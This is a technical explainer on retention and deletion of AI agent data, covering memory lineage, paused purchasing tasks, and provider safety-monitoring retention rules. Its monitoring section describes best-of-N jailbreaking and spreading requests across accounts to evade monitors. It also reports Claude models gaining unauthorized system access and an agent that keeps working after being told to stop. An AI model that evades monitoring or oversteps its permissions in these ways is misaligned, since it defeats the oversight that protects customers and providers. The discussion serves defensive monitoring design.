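Users get worse answers when these memories are lost. On a score that measures word overlap with the correct answers, the session-level system fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after forgetting 1% of turns. The researchers restored it to 27.9 by having the model write the lost memories again from the surviving sources, a process called re-derivation. This took 19 minutes for 169 sessions on one high-end graphics processor. The system with four-turn windows scored 31.8 before forgetting and lost only about one point. However, it copied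 68 of the 71 secrets exactly into its memories, compared with 60 for the session-level system, so it needs lineage even more.

### When age triggers the deletion

Ameur and colleagues built Linera for forget requests, in which a user specifies what to forget. A retention limit instead deletes the oldest items, so different memories remain.

Under a 30-day limit, a summary of a 22-turn session lasts for almost the full 30 days, because all 22 turns took place on the same day and expire together. About one-thirtieth of the sources expire each day, and if these were a random selection, the summary would have a 53% chance of being lost every day. Because sources expire by age, their number doesn't matter much. Under a limit of *T* days, if the oldest source is *a* days old when the software writes the memory, the memory lasts *T* − *a* days.

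Four-turn windows are therefore unnecessary for this purpose, and the agent can safely summarize a whole day's work at once. Reading older memories still shortens the life of a new one, which inherits the earliest expiry date among the notes the agent reads. If the software adds three notes chosen at random from the previous 30 days, the new memory will last an average of 7.5 days. With nine notes, the average falls to three days.

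Age-based deletion also allows a simpler use of keys. The manufacturer could create one key for each future expiry date and encrypt each item with the key for the date set by the inherited-expiry rule. Destroying the key on that date would make the original notes and everything derived from them unreadable. The software would need to store only a date with each item, not its full lineage. Ameur and colleagues did not test this arrangement. Their test of group keys doesn't count against it, because the software in that test re-encrypted the rest of the group with a new key after each forget request, whereas here the whole group expires together. However, a single item can't easily be removed early, so a company that also receives many forget requests would be better off with something like Linera.

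With either system, backups no longer extend the manufacturer's seven-day limit to 43 days. If the deletion job destroys the key by day 8, an intruder who arrives later and copies a backup gets only unreadable data. The manufacturer cannot encrypt the model provider's log this way, so that copy lasts as long as before.

This works only if the backups don't include old keys. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that SQLite, a common database, leaves deleted keys in unused parts of its file until something overwrites them. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping Linera's secret in a hardware security module, a device designed to protect keys. An operator can't prove that it kept no copy of a key, just as it can't prove that it kept no copy of the data. Ameur and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that an operator using such a module could show that no key to the deleted data exists anywhere.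 The signed deletion certificate that Chakraborttii and colleagues propose has the same limitation.

### Choosing a deletion method

| Method | What it achieves | What can remain | Cost in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row deletion | Removes the item from normal searches | Text in unused file space, history tables, backups and derived memories | Almost none |
| Index rebuilding | Removes deleted embeddings from the live index | Older copies of the index, and derived text | 2.25 seconds after 500 deletions |
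| Cryptographic erasure | Makes every encrypted copy unreadable | Unencrypted copies, and derived memories unless their keys are linked or share an expiry date | 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings; about 9 milliseconds per request in a Linera store of a million items |
| Re-derivation | Replaces summaries lost in the deletion | Anything that the surviving sources repeat | 19 minutes for 169 sessions |

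Chakraborttii and colleagues' comparison is a little unfair to index rebuilding. They counted it as a failure because an attacker who had copied the index beforehand could still recover the text. But they encrypted the embeddings only at the time of deletion, and they concede that their method doesn't protect embeddings copied before then either. Encrypting the embeddings as soon as the software creates them, as Linera does, also makes earlier copies of the files useless once the key is gone. Rebuilding the index is still worthwhile afterward, because searches found only about 90% of the results they should have when unreadable entries were left in it.

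For a purchasing agent with a seven-day limit, the manufacturer could start by applying inherited expiry, turning off the summarizing of older summaries, and clearing the history table and search index every night. These steps need no new cryptography and would remove the discount from the live store by day 8. If the manufacturer is worried about stolen backups, the next step is encryption with a separate key for each expiry date. Re-derivation should rarely be needed, because under this schedule a daily summary expires only when the notes behind it do.

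## Letting long tasks pause and resume under short lifetimes

The manufacturer's seven-day limit works well for an order the purchasing agent finishes the same afternoon. Many orders take longer because the supplier has to confirm a delivery date or a director has to sign. While the agent waits, its software keeps the task in a checkpoint, along with the contract text and prices that the limit is meant to remove. If the seven days run out before the director signs, the agent may be unable to finish the order.

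### What a paused task has to save

The model keeps nothing between calls, so everything the agent needs after a pause has to come from storage or from opening the original documents again. For the purchasing task, that means roughly the following:

| What the software saves | Example | If it expires during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Order 500 units for delivery before March | The agent can't continue, or guesses the goal from what is left |
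| Progress | Finance has approved the draft; nobody has placed the order | The agent repeats steps |
| Tool results | The contract, the price list, the supplier's quote | The agent reads them again, or relies on a summary |
| Permissions | The agent may spend up to €50,000 | The agent has to ask again, or works under the wrong limit |
| Pending approvals | The director's signature on version 2 of the order | The signature arrives and the software can't match it to an order |

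If the whole checkpoint is gone, the task stops. The buyer gets an error message and has to start again, which wastes time but usually does no other harm.

Losing only part of the checkpoint can be worse. Suppose the agent places the order on Friday and its software records that step, but the record expires over the weekend. On Monday the agent still has the goal but no record of the order, so it buys another 500 units. The purchasing system can prevent this by requiring a unique number with each order and rejecting a second order with the same number.

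A faulty summary is harder to catch. The contract might grant the 18% discount only on orders above 400 units, but the summary might mention the discount without that condition. If the contract text expires and the summary remains, the agent will still apply 18% after the buyer cuts the order to 300 units, and nobody will see an error. The software should therefore delete all of a task's working state at once, and check that every part is present before letting the model continue.

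Permissions need different treatment because a saved permission may no longer be valid when the task resumes. For example, the director who allowed the agent to spend €50,000 may have left the company. The software should look up the current permission whenever the task resumes. It can handle logins the same way. Anthropic's *Start a session* describes agent sessions that refer by ID to a vault, a separate store of credentials that Anthropic keeps up to date. The task's saved state then needs only the vault's ID instead of the password.

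### What forgetting too early costs

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) measured how deleting remembered facts affects a model's answers. The test set has 530 questions, each with about ten remembered statements, some outdated. For example, a user says "I live in Boston" in January and "I moved to Austin" in February. The software labeled each statement as current or outdated, then removed the outdated ones before the model answered.

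On 204 of the questions, removal with perfect labels raised the accuracy of three models by 19 to 23 percentage points, compared with showing them everything. Vinayaka then changed labels at random. When each label had a 50% chance of being wrong, removal lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

Labeling errors did more harm when they removed current statements. In a separate test on 150 questions with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka changed 20% of labels in one direction at a time. Removal still gained 18 points when the errors left outdated statements in, but only about 5 when they took current ones out. This makes sense, because a model that sees both Boston and Austin can still choose Austin, but it can't if Austin has been removed.

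A retention limit deletes statements based only on their age, so whenever a task lasts longer than the limit, it makes the more harmful error of deleting facts the task still needs. The size of the effect could be quite different in a real purchasing task, because the test used template questions and models that are no longer the newest, and it deleted facts from single questions rather than from a task lasting days.

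Wrong labels also lowered scores, even when every statement was kept. With badly corrupted labels, one model scored about 12 points lower than it did on the same statements without labels. An agent with access to the full contract can therefore still make mistakes if an old note describes a valid clause as replaced.

Vinayaka recommends testing deletion on matching data first, and keeping everything if no such test is possible. In the experiment, this approach gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. But the advice concerns accuracy, and the experiment assigned no penalty to a stolen contract, even though keeping everything also leaves everything available to an intruder.

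### How long a pause the limit should allow

Suppose a task's pauses last 8 hours on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short pauses are common and long ones increasingly rare. Suppose also that the limit runs from the last activity. The chance that one pause outlasts a limit of *L* hours is

e^(−*L*/8)

With a 24-hour limit, this is 5%. That may sound tolerable, but a task with *n* pauses survives only if every one of them ends in time. The chance of that is

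(1 − e^(−*L*/8))^*n*

| Limit since last activity | One pause exceeds it | A task with 20 pauses survives |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 5% | 0.36 |
| 48 hours | 0.2% | 0.95 |
| 72 hours | 0.01% | 0.998 |

Under the 24-hour limit, almost two-thirds of such tasks fail. If the agent starts over after each failure, it needs an average of 2.8 attempts and about 36 pauses to finish a job that should have had 20. It may also open the contract on each attempt, so a limit meant to reduce the number of copies can increase it if the limit is too short.

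Raising the limit from 24 to 72 hours adds little exposure. Under either limit, the software has to keep a task's state while the task is active. The longer limit keeps that state for at most two more days after the last activity. If the software deletes the state as soon as a task ends, the extra two days apply only to abandoned tasks.

Approval times in an office don't closely follow an exponential distribution. An order that goes to a director at 5 p.m. on Friday and comes back at 9 a.m. on Monday has waited 64 hours. The formula puts the chance of a pause that long at about 0.03%, but this one could happen every week. A public holiday on Monday extends the wait to 88 hours, which a 72-hour limit doesn't cover. The manufacturer should check how long its approvals take, and 96 hours seems a better limit for this example.

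All of this assumes that activity renews the limit. If the software counts from the start of the task instead, the limit has to cover the whole task, including any pauses.

### How products handle paused tasks

Services for long tasks often keep a task's state until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a hosted service that runs the agent loop for the customer. Sessions can resume after pauses because Anthropic stores the conversation, the agent's outputs and the state of the isolated computer (sandbox) where the agent works. Transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. The service is not covered by zero data retention (ZDR) because it stores this data.

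A company can't solve the problem with its general retention setting either. Anthropic lets Enterprise customers set a period of at least 30 days for chats and projects, but that period doesn't apply to Managed Agents.

The conflict is clearest in Anthropic's newer ZDR arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which Anthropic does not run Managed Agents sessions. Sessions do run under the older ZDR arrangement, but it doesn't cover their data. The exception is for customers who host the whole Managed Agents service themselves, not just the sandbox, and store the transcripts.

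OpenAI treats its agent and conversation services the same way. For conversations, it keeps even the abuse-monitoring copy until deletion, instead of for the usual 30 days.

OpenAI's background mode keeps data for much less time. A program requests a response that may take several minutes, disconnects, and checks later whether the response is ready. For customers with ZDR, OpenAI stores the response data on disk for roughly 10 minutes. If the connection drops while the response is streaming, the program can request the rest by giving the number of the last event it received.

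Ten minutes is long enough to recover from a brief network failure, but not to get a director's signature. Background mode stores one response, so the developer has to save the rest of the task elsewhere. A program that is offline for half an hour may lose the response and have to resend the request. If the model had already placed an order through an outside tool, that order would still exist, so the program should check for it before resending.

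The Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects agents to outside tools, has an extension called *Tasks* for slow jobs, including those that need human approval. The outside server answers a request with a task ID, which the agent's software uses to check progress, answer questions and collect the result. The software should save the ID so that it can resume after a crash.

The server sets each task's lifetime in milliseconds. According to *Tasks*, the Model Context Protocol's detailed specification, the lifetime runs from the task's creation, though the server may change it later or set no limit. Once the lifetime ends, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it at any time. In one of the specification's examples, a task with a one-hour lifetime waits for a person to type their name. If the person took longer than an hour, the server could delete the task before they answered.

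The software may then be unable to tell whether the job finished before the server deleted the task. A server that has deleted an expired task can give the same "not found" reply that it would give for a mistyped ID. The manufacturer's software should save the expiry time along with the task ID, and check the order in the purchasing system before trying again.

Default settings can make this worse. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_tasks* documents a toolkit for building agents that supports an earlier, experimental version of these tasks. By default, it requests a lifetime of one minute but waits up to five minutes for a result. In that version, a server could delete an expired task whatever its status, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for C#. A three-minute job could therefore be deleted while the toolkit was still waiting for it, unless the server had granted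 a longer lifetime than requested.

By contrast, *Data Retention* from Coder, a software development platform, explains that the software never deletes active agent conversations and, by default, deletes archived ones after 30 days. This rule keeps paused tasks from expiring, but a conversation that no one archives is kept indefinitely.

| Service | How long it keeps a task's state | An order waiting 64 hours for a signature |
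|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Until the customer deletes it | Survives |
| OpenAI agents and conversations | Until the customer deletes them | Survives |
| OpenAI background mode under ZDR | Roughly 10 minutes | Lost, unless the customer saved it |
| Model Context Protocol tasks | As long as the server chooses, counted from creation | Depends on the server |
| Coder conversations | 30 days by default, once archived | Survives |

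None of these services both keeps a task safe until the work is done and then deletes it automatically, so the manufacturer has to arrange that itself.

### Keeping the state with the customer

A provider can avoid long storage if the customer holds the task's state and sends it back when the task resumes. Model Context Protocol (2026) adopted this approach in a revision dated July 28, 2026, which removes shared sessions from the protocol. If a server needs an answer from the user partway through a request, it returns the question with a text string that records its progress. The agent's software keeps the string and sends it back with the answer. Any of the server's machines can then continue, even if none has stored anything about the task.

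The customer, rather than the server, now needs a retention limit for that task. The string in the protocol's published example is encoded in base64, which anyone can decode, and contains a step number and the names of three files. If a real string contained the discount, anyone with the customer's logs could read it. A server that puts confidential details in the string should encrypt it. It should also sign the string so that nobody can raise an approved amount from €5,000 to €50,000 while the task is paused.

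Customers who run the agent loop themselves have the same responsibility. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that agents built with its developer toolkit, the Agent SDK, save their session state locally or on external storage. Anthropic also says that its coding tool, Claude Code, stores session transcripts in plain text on the user's computer.

If the manufacturer moves from hosted sessions to its own storage, it can choose the deletion date, but it also has to run the deletion job, keep the data out of long-lived backups and deal with transcripts on employees' laptops. If it does none of this, it may end up with copies it can't find, whereas it could have deleted the hosted copy with one request.

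Resuming from the customer's copy costs more after a long pause. In a thread that 6keZbCECT2uB started, a member of the Claude Code team explained that a session left idle for over an hour loses all benefit from the prompt cache, so the model has to process every message again. No information is lost when the cache expires, but resuming is slower and more expensive.

**Encrypted reasoning.** Claude models reason through a problem before answering, and a resumed task may benefit from that reasoning. Anthropic returns the reasoning to the customer in "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back with each later request. The blocks are encrypted, so a thief who copies them can't read the reasoning.

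These blocks don't work well with a retention limit. Claude Fable 5.2 checks whether anything before a block has changed, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. If the customer has edited an earlier message, the API returns an error. If the manufacturer removes the contract from the conversation on day 7, all the reasoning the model produced after reading it becomes unusable. To keep that reasoning, the manufacturer must also keep the readable contract.

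Anthropic says developers can choose a setting that discards the affected reasoning blocks instead of returning an error, so the task can continue without them. Blocks from Fable 5.2 also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it, and the API discards them if the task moves to a different model. They are useful for resuming after a short break, but a ten-day task shouldn't depend on them.

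When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, a model can condense it, a process called compaction. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can do this without keeping a copy. Anthropic returns the condensed version with the response, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request. OpenAI retains no data from compaction when the developer has turned storage off.

Compaction shortens the state but can lose something important. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping the 400-unit condition, the chance that it will be gone after 20 rewrites is about one in three. The condensed version may also include the discount. Under inherited expiry, the condensed version has to expire on day 7, with the reading of the contract it came from, which is too soon for a ten-day task.

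### Saving less and deleting it on time

The manufacturer can avoid this problem by saving a pointer to the contract, such as "contract 4417, version 3, clause 12", instead of its text. When the agent needs the price, the software opens the clause again. The checkpoint contains no contract terms, so it can last longer than seven days without storing the discount.

Pointers also protect against outdated information. In an example from Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, an assistant remembers a manager saying that a project is due on December 15. The official schedule later moves the due date to November 18, but the assistant still answers "December 15". Microsoft recommends that agents remember a user's preferences but look up dates in the system that maintains them. If that system is unavailable, the agent should give a saved date only if company policy permits it, and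 should include the date's source and age.

A pointer fails if someone moves or deletes the document. It also fails if the agent has lost permission to read it, although in that case the task probably should stop. Reopening the source is a greater concern for containment because it creates new copies. If the agent rereads the contract on day 10, the provider's logs may contain it until day 40 instead of day 30. Rereading also exposes the agent again to any malicious instructions hidden in the document.

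The agent should therefore open the contract only for steps that need it, not every time it resumes. The software should return only the price clause.

Some pointers give access by themselves. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to treat a task ID as proof that its holder may see the task. Anyone who finds such an ID in a log could retrieve the result until the server deletes it. A contract number is a safer pointer because the document system still checks who is asking.

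**Renewable leases.** The remaining state needs an expiry date that moves later as the task makes progress. A renewable lease does this by applying sliding expiry, with a maximum age, to the task. For example, the state could expire 96 hours after the latest progress, and no later than 14 days after the task started. The task extension described above allows this, because a server can change a task's lifetime while the task is running.

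Only a new result or a reply from a person should renew a lease. If the software checks every hour whether the director has signed, and each check renews the lease, a forgotten order will last until the hard maximum. The maximum can also end a task that people still need, so the software should warn the buyer a day ahead. Someone other than the buyer should have to approve any extension, because otherwise the buyer could keep putting off the maximum.

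Once the order is complete, the agent no longer needs the state, so the software can delete it before the lease runs out. But completion is hard to recognize. In Managed Agents, a session that has finished its work becomes "idle", according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. Anthropic explains that a session is also idle while it waits for a person to confirm an action or when it reaches a spending limit. A cleanup script that deleted every idle session would therefore delete sessions for orders still awaiting a signature.

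The purchasing system is a better trigger because it records whether the order has gone through. The manufacturer should also check what deletion removes. Deleting a session removes its record, events and sandbox, including files the agent produced there, so the software has to download the finished order first. Anthropic leaves memory stores, vaults and uploaded files in place, so someone has to delete an uploaded contract separately. Archiving a session stops new activity but preserves its history.

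Canceled tasks need the same care, because the Model Context Protocol specification requires a server to acknowledge a request to cancel but not to stop the work. The agent's software is allowed to delete its state as soon as it sends the request. If it does, and the server places the order anyway, the manufacturer may not find out until 500 parts arrive. The software should keep the order number until the supplier or the purchasing system confirms the cancellation.

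### A ten-day order under a seven-day limit

Suppose the agent starts on day 0 and the order will be ready on day 10. The contract terms have a seven-day retention limit. The manufacturer could extend the limit for this task, but then the full contract would stay in the checkpoint for all ten days. Separating the record of the task from the contract would be simpler and safer.

The software keeps a short form for each order, with fields for the step reached, the part number, the quantity, the contract reference, the order number and the approvals received. The form accepts only valid codes, dates, quantities and yes-or-no answers, with no field for a price or free text. Inherited expiry, if strictly applied, would delete even this form on day 7, because the agent filled it in after reading the contract. The manufacturer can reasonably make an exception, since the fields can hold almost none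 of the contract's terms.

| Data | Where it is | When the software deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Order form | The manufacturer's database | At completion, after 96 hours without progress, or on day 14 |
| Contract | The document system | Not covered by the agent's limit |
| Conversation, tool results and checkpoints | The agent's working storage | At each long pause |
| Draft order and approvals | The purchasing system | Under the rules for business records |
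| Logs that include contract text | The manufacturer's logging system | Seven days after each reading |
| Credentials | A separate vault | Not part of the task's state |

On day 0 the agent reads the price clause and drafts the order in the purchasing system. The software then deletes the conversation and all the task's checkpoints.

The director receives the draft at 5 p.m. on Friday, day 4, and returns it signed at 9 a.m. on Monday. The pause has lasted 64 hours, so the 96-hour lease has not expired. The software confirms that the signature belongs to the current version of the order. The agent then asks the supplier for a delivery date, which it can do without the contract.

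The supplier replies on day 10. Before placing the order, the software checks that the contract is still version 3, and the agent rereads the price clause to confirm the total. If the total differs from the one the director signed, the task stops and the buyer decides what to do. Otherwise the software places the order under its unique number, waits for the purchasing system to confirm it, and deletes the form.

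An intruder who copies the agent's working storage and the order forms on day 5 learns that the manufacturer is buying 500 units under contract 4417, but not the discount. The logs still contain the clause from day 0, and the second reading keeps it there until day 17, or later if the deletion job is delayed. The manufacturer can shorten this period by leaving tool results out of the logs. The draft order also shows the discounted price, so the purchasing system needs its own access controls.

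This design takes some engineering, and the agent has to rebuild its understanding of the order after every long pause. For a less confidential contract, a hosted session may be good enough, provided the manufacturer's own software deletes it when the order closes, or on day 14 at the latest. The contract would then stay in the provider's transcript for the full ten days, which the supplier might accept if the manufacturer asked before the work began.

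## Records that safety monitoring, courts and laws require to be kept

By day 8, the manufacturer's deletion job has removed the supplier's discount from the purchasing agent's memory and logs. If someone stole the contract on day 2, the job may also have removed the evidence the manufacturer needs to tell which suppliers to warn. The model provider may also need records to notice that a thief is using the manufacturer's account. A court or a law can require a company to keep data that its own schedule would delete. The manufacturer therefore has to keep some records longer than seven days, though most of them don't need to contain the discount.

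### What investigators lose when logs expire

Suppose an intruder takes over the agent's account and has it email contracts to an outside address. The security team finds out 14 days later. If the team has complete logs, it may find that the agent sent three contracts, and the company can warn those three suppliers. Without logs, the team has to assume that the intruder got everything the agent read in those 14 days, which is 280 contracts if the agent read 20 a day.

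Deleting logs early can make a leak harder to contain. A company can't withdraw a shared link or change a stolen password if it doesn't know that an agent shared the link or read the password.

In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases. If the time to discovery is exponentially distributed with median *m*, the chance that an intruder is still unnoticed after *L* days is 2^(−*L*/*m*). This is also the chance that logs kept for *L* days no longer cover the intruder's first day when the investigation starts.

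| Logs kept for | First day missing, median stay of 14 days | First day missing, median stay of 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 71% | 96% |
| 30 days | 23% | 84% |
| 90 days | 1% | 60% |
| 1 year | Under 0.1% | 13% |

Very long break-ins are probably more common in reality than in this distribution, so the middle column is likely too optimistic. Even so, a seven-day log usually won't show how a break-in began, and a company worried about spies should keep some kind of log for a year.

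The first day matters most because it usually shows how the intruder got in. If the manufacturer doesn't know that, it may change the stolen password but leave the way in open.

### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Model providers also want logs to detect misuse of their models. They already run automated checks on single requests, but an attacker can split the work into requests that each look harmless.

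Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Together, the two conversations may suggest a planned cyberattack.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A monitor that sees only one variation can easily mistake it for an odd question. The same page lists state-sponsored espionage and data extortion among the campaigns that a monitor can detect only by comparing many requests.

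A simplified calculation shows how much the comparison helps. Suppose 5% of an attacker's requests look suspicious, compared with 1% of an ordinary user's. If the monitor raised an alarm at every suspicious request, it would wrongly flag an ordinary user about twice in every 200 requests. If it instead raised an alarm only when an account reached seven suspicious requests in 200, it would catch 88% of attackers and wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 ordinary users.

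At ten requests a day, the monitor needs 20 days of records to do this. Five days of records cover only 50 requests. Keeping false alarms as rare as before then requires an alarm threshold of four, at which the monitor catches only 24% of attackers.

An attacker could also spread the 200 requests over ten accounts, so that each account has about one suspicious request. A count per account wouldn't be enough to detect this, because the monitor would have to link the accounts to each other.

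This kind of monitoring protects the customer when credentials are stolen. If a thief uses the manufacturer's API key, the thief's requests come from a valid account and may stand out only because they differ from what the purchasing agent normally does. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved stolen enterprise credentials. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, an operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report targeted roughly 50 organizations. In that operation, an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

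The agent itself can also be the problem. Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026, that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps working after being told to stop. A monitor can recognize this only if it still has the stop instruction when it sees the agent's later actions.

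This doesn't prove that the provider needs the full text, because the monitor in the calculation above could keep one yes-or-no flag per request and delete the prompts. But flags record only what the monitor was checking for at the time. If an investigator learns on day 20 that a group of attackers always uses a certain phrase, they can find earlier uses of it only if the prompts were kept. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly in 2026 about how much text to keep and who should hold it.

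### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to everyone else. It classed both as "Covered Models", its category for models whose misuse poses elevated risk. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and responses to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the category on November 9.

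The rule changed little for most customers, because Anthropic was already keeping their data. It mainly affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to accept 30 days of storage or use an older model. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the cloud provider holds the retained data.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, for example after an automated system has flagged the content, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. In June, Anthropic had described the first exception more narrowly, as data that was part of a safety investigation. A flag is easier to trigger than an investigation, so Anthropic could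 keep some of a customer's prompts well beyond 30 days.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called its data retention rule a real risk to the business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but essential for catching attacks that span multiple requests. Many customers in regulated industries objected, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

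### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced on August 19 that it would keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. It was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

OpenAI describes two versions. In the first, for customers with ZDR, prompts and responses stay on infrastructure the customer controls. In the second, which is in development, OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. In both, OpenAI's automated systems examine the content. If they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert and OpenAI gets only the category and severity.

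OpenAI can act on that signal, for example by restricting the account. A customer that thinks the signal is a false alarm can investigate with its own records and choose whether to show OpenAI any of them. The ZDR exception for images that may show child sexual abuse still applies, because US law requires OpenAI to report such material.

The system is for eligible businesses and API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans never had ZDR and their data settings stay the same. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. A company considering the system has reason to ask for that paper, since the August announcement doesn't explain how the automated systems read encrypted content or how a customer could check that nobody else reads it.

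*OpenAI新增AI安全层*, a Chinese-language article by the trade publication CBINEWS (2026), reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the design feasible because security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation. He thinks it will be hard to verify, however, and notes that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some data. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the customer has to keep that data and investigate alerts itself. If the manufacturer deletes its copy after an hour, it will have no record to check an alert against.

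Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner can't look into. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because a customer that has checked one version of the monitoring program has to check the next one too.

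### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm reports that Anthropic was preparing something similar, according to the technology news site The Stack. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under ordinary ZDR.

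With EFS, Anthropic's customers keep prompts and responses in their own cloud storage. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen credentials. When these systems find something, they create a report called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can retrieve from the customer's storage or through an API. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so a company can send it to its usual security software without spreading the contract further.

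Customers can encrypt the stored data with their own keys. This prevents a thief who copies only the storage from reading the data, but Anthropic's monitoring software must still read the text to analyze it. The protection therefore depends on that software doing only what Anthropic says it does, which is the same verification problem Gogia raised about OpenAI's system.

The customer should also check that it has turned on each option it needs, because Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. A customer that turned on only the storage might wrongly assume that it had the other two.

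Sending alerts to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. If someone steals the manufacturer's API key, the manufacturer's security team is best placed to recognize that its purchasing agent never works at 3 a.m. But if the customer is a criminal who set up a company to get access, they could ignore the Safety Cases. OpenAI's design handles that situation better because OpenAI also gets a signal. Anthropic has other defenses against such a customer, including checking each request as it arrives and choosing which organizations to admit.

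| | Standard Covered Model rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless the customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer |
| Who at the provider can read the text | Approved reviewers, in limited cases | Nobody, with fully automated review | Nobody, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
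| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Status | In force since June 9, 2026 | Public beta since November 2026 | OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September 2026 |

The first customers got Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Monday, November 23, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). It is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet through Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, so the data stays in that provider's environment. In late November, Anthropic was still offering eligible customers interim zero data retention for their internal business applications, and the offer now included Fable 5.2. Anthropic can change or withdraw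 this offer. The June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

### What a copy in the customer's own cloud changes

Europa Press reports that customers must keep the prompts and responses for 30 days, so CX Today's headline, which describes Anthropic as dropping the retention requirement, is misleading. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that where a mandatory copy is stored is a separate question from whether one exists. The Stack describes the data as falling under the customers' own retention policies. A manufacturer should treat 30 days as the minimum and use its own policy to make sure the data isn't kept longer.

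In the example of the supplier's discount, EFS adds a copy kept for 30 days to a system that otherwise has a seven-day limit. An intruder in the manufacturer's network might well reach this copy, because it is in a storage account that the manufacturer runs, but couldn't reach logs held by Anthropic. If the agent makes 200 requests a day, the account holds 6,000 of them, and many contain the full contract. An intruder would probably find these more useful than a week of the agent's notes.

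Still, customer-held storage can be safer for a company with a capable security team, because the company can set the access rules and see who has opened the files. The manufacturer should put the data in a separate cloud account with its own administrators, and give the purchasing agent no permission to read it. It should also check for leftover versions, because Amazon S3, one of the supported storage services, can be set to keep old versions of files. With that setting on, an ordinary delete command only hides the file behind a marker.

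A small manufacturer without such a team may be better off leaving the 30-day copy with the provider. It could also use an older Claude model under ZDR for confidential contracts and Fable 5.2 for other work.

### How a lawsuit stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

A legal hold is a duty to preserve data for a court case, and it overrides scheduled deletion. The best-known example for AI data comes from The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output data it would otherwise have deleted, at the request of the Times and other plaintiffs.

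OpenAI usually removed deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that a court order stopped this for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for API customers without zero data retention. Deleted chats still disappeared from users' accounts, but OpenAI kept copies in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

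The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also didn't affect requests under ZDR, because OpenAI had never stored them. For a company that wants to keep its suppliers' prices out of other people's lawsuits, this is a strong argument for choosing ZDR over a short deletion period, since a court can suspend a 30-day deletion schedule as late as day 29.

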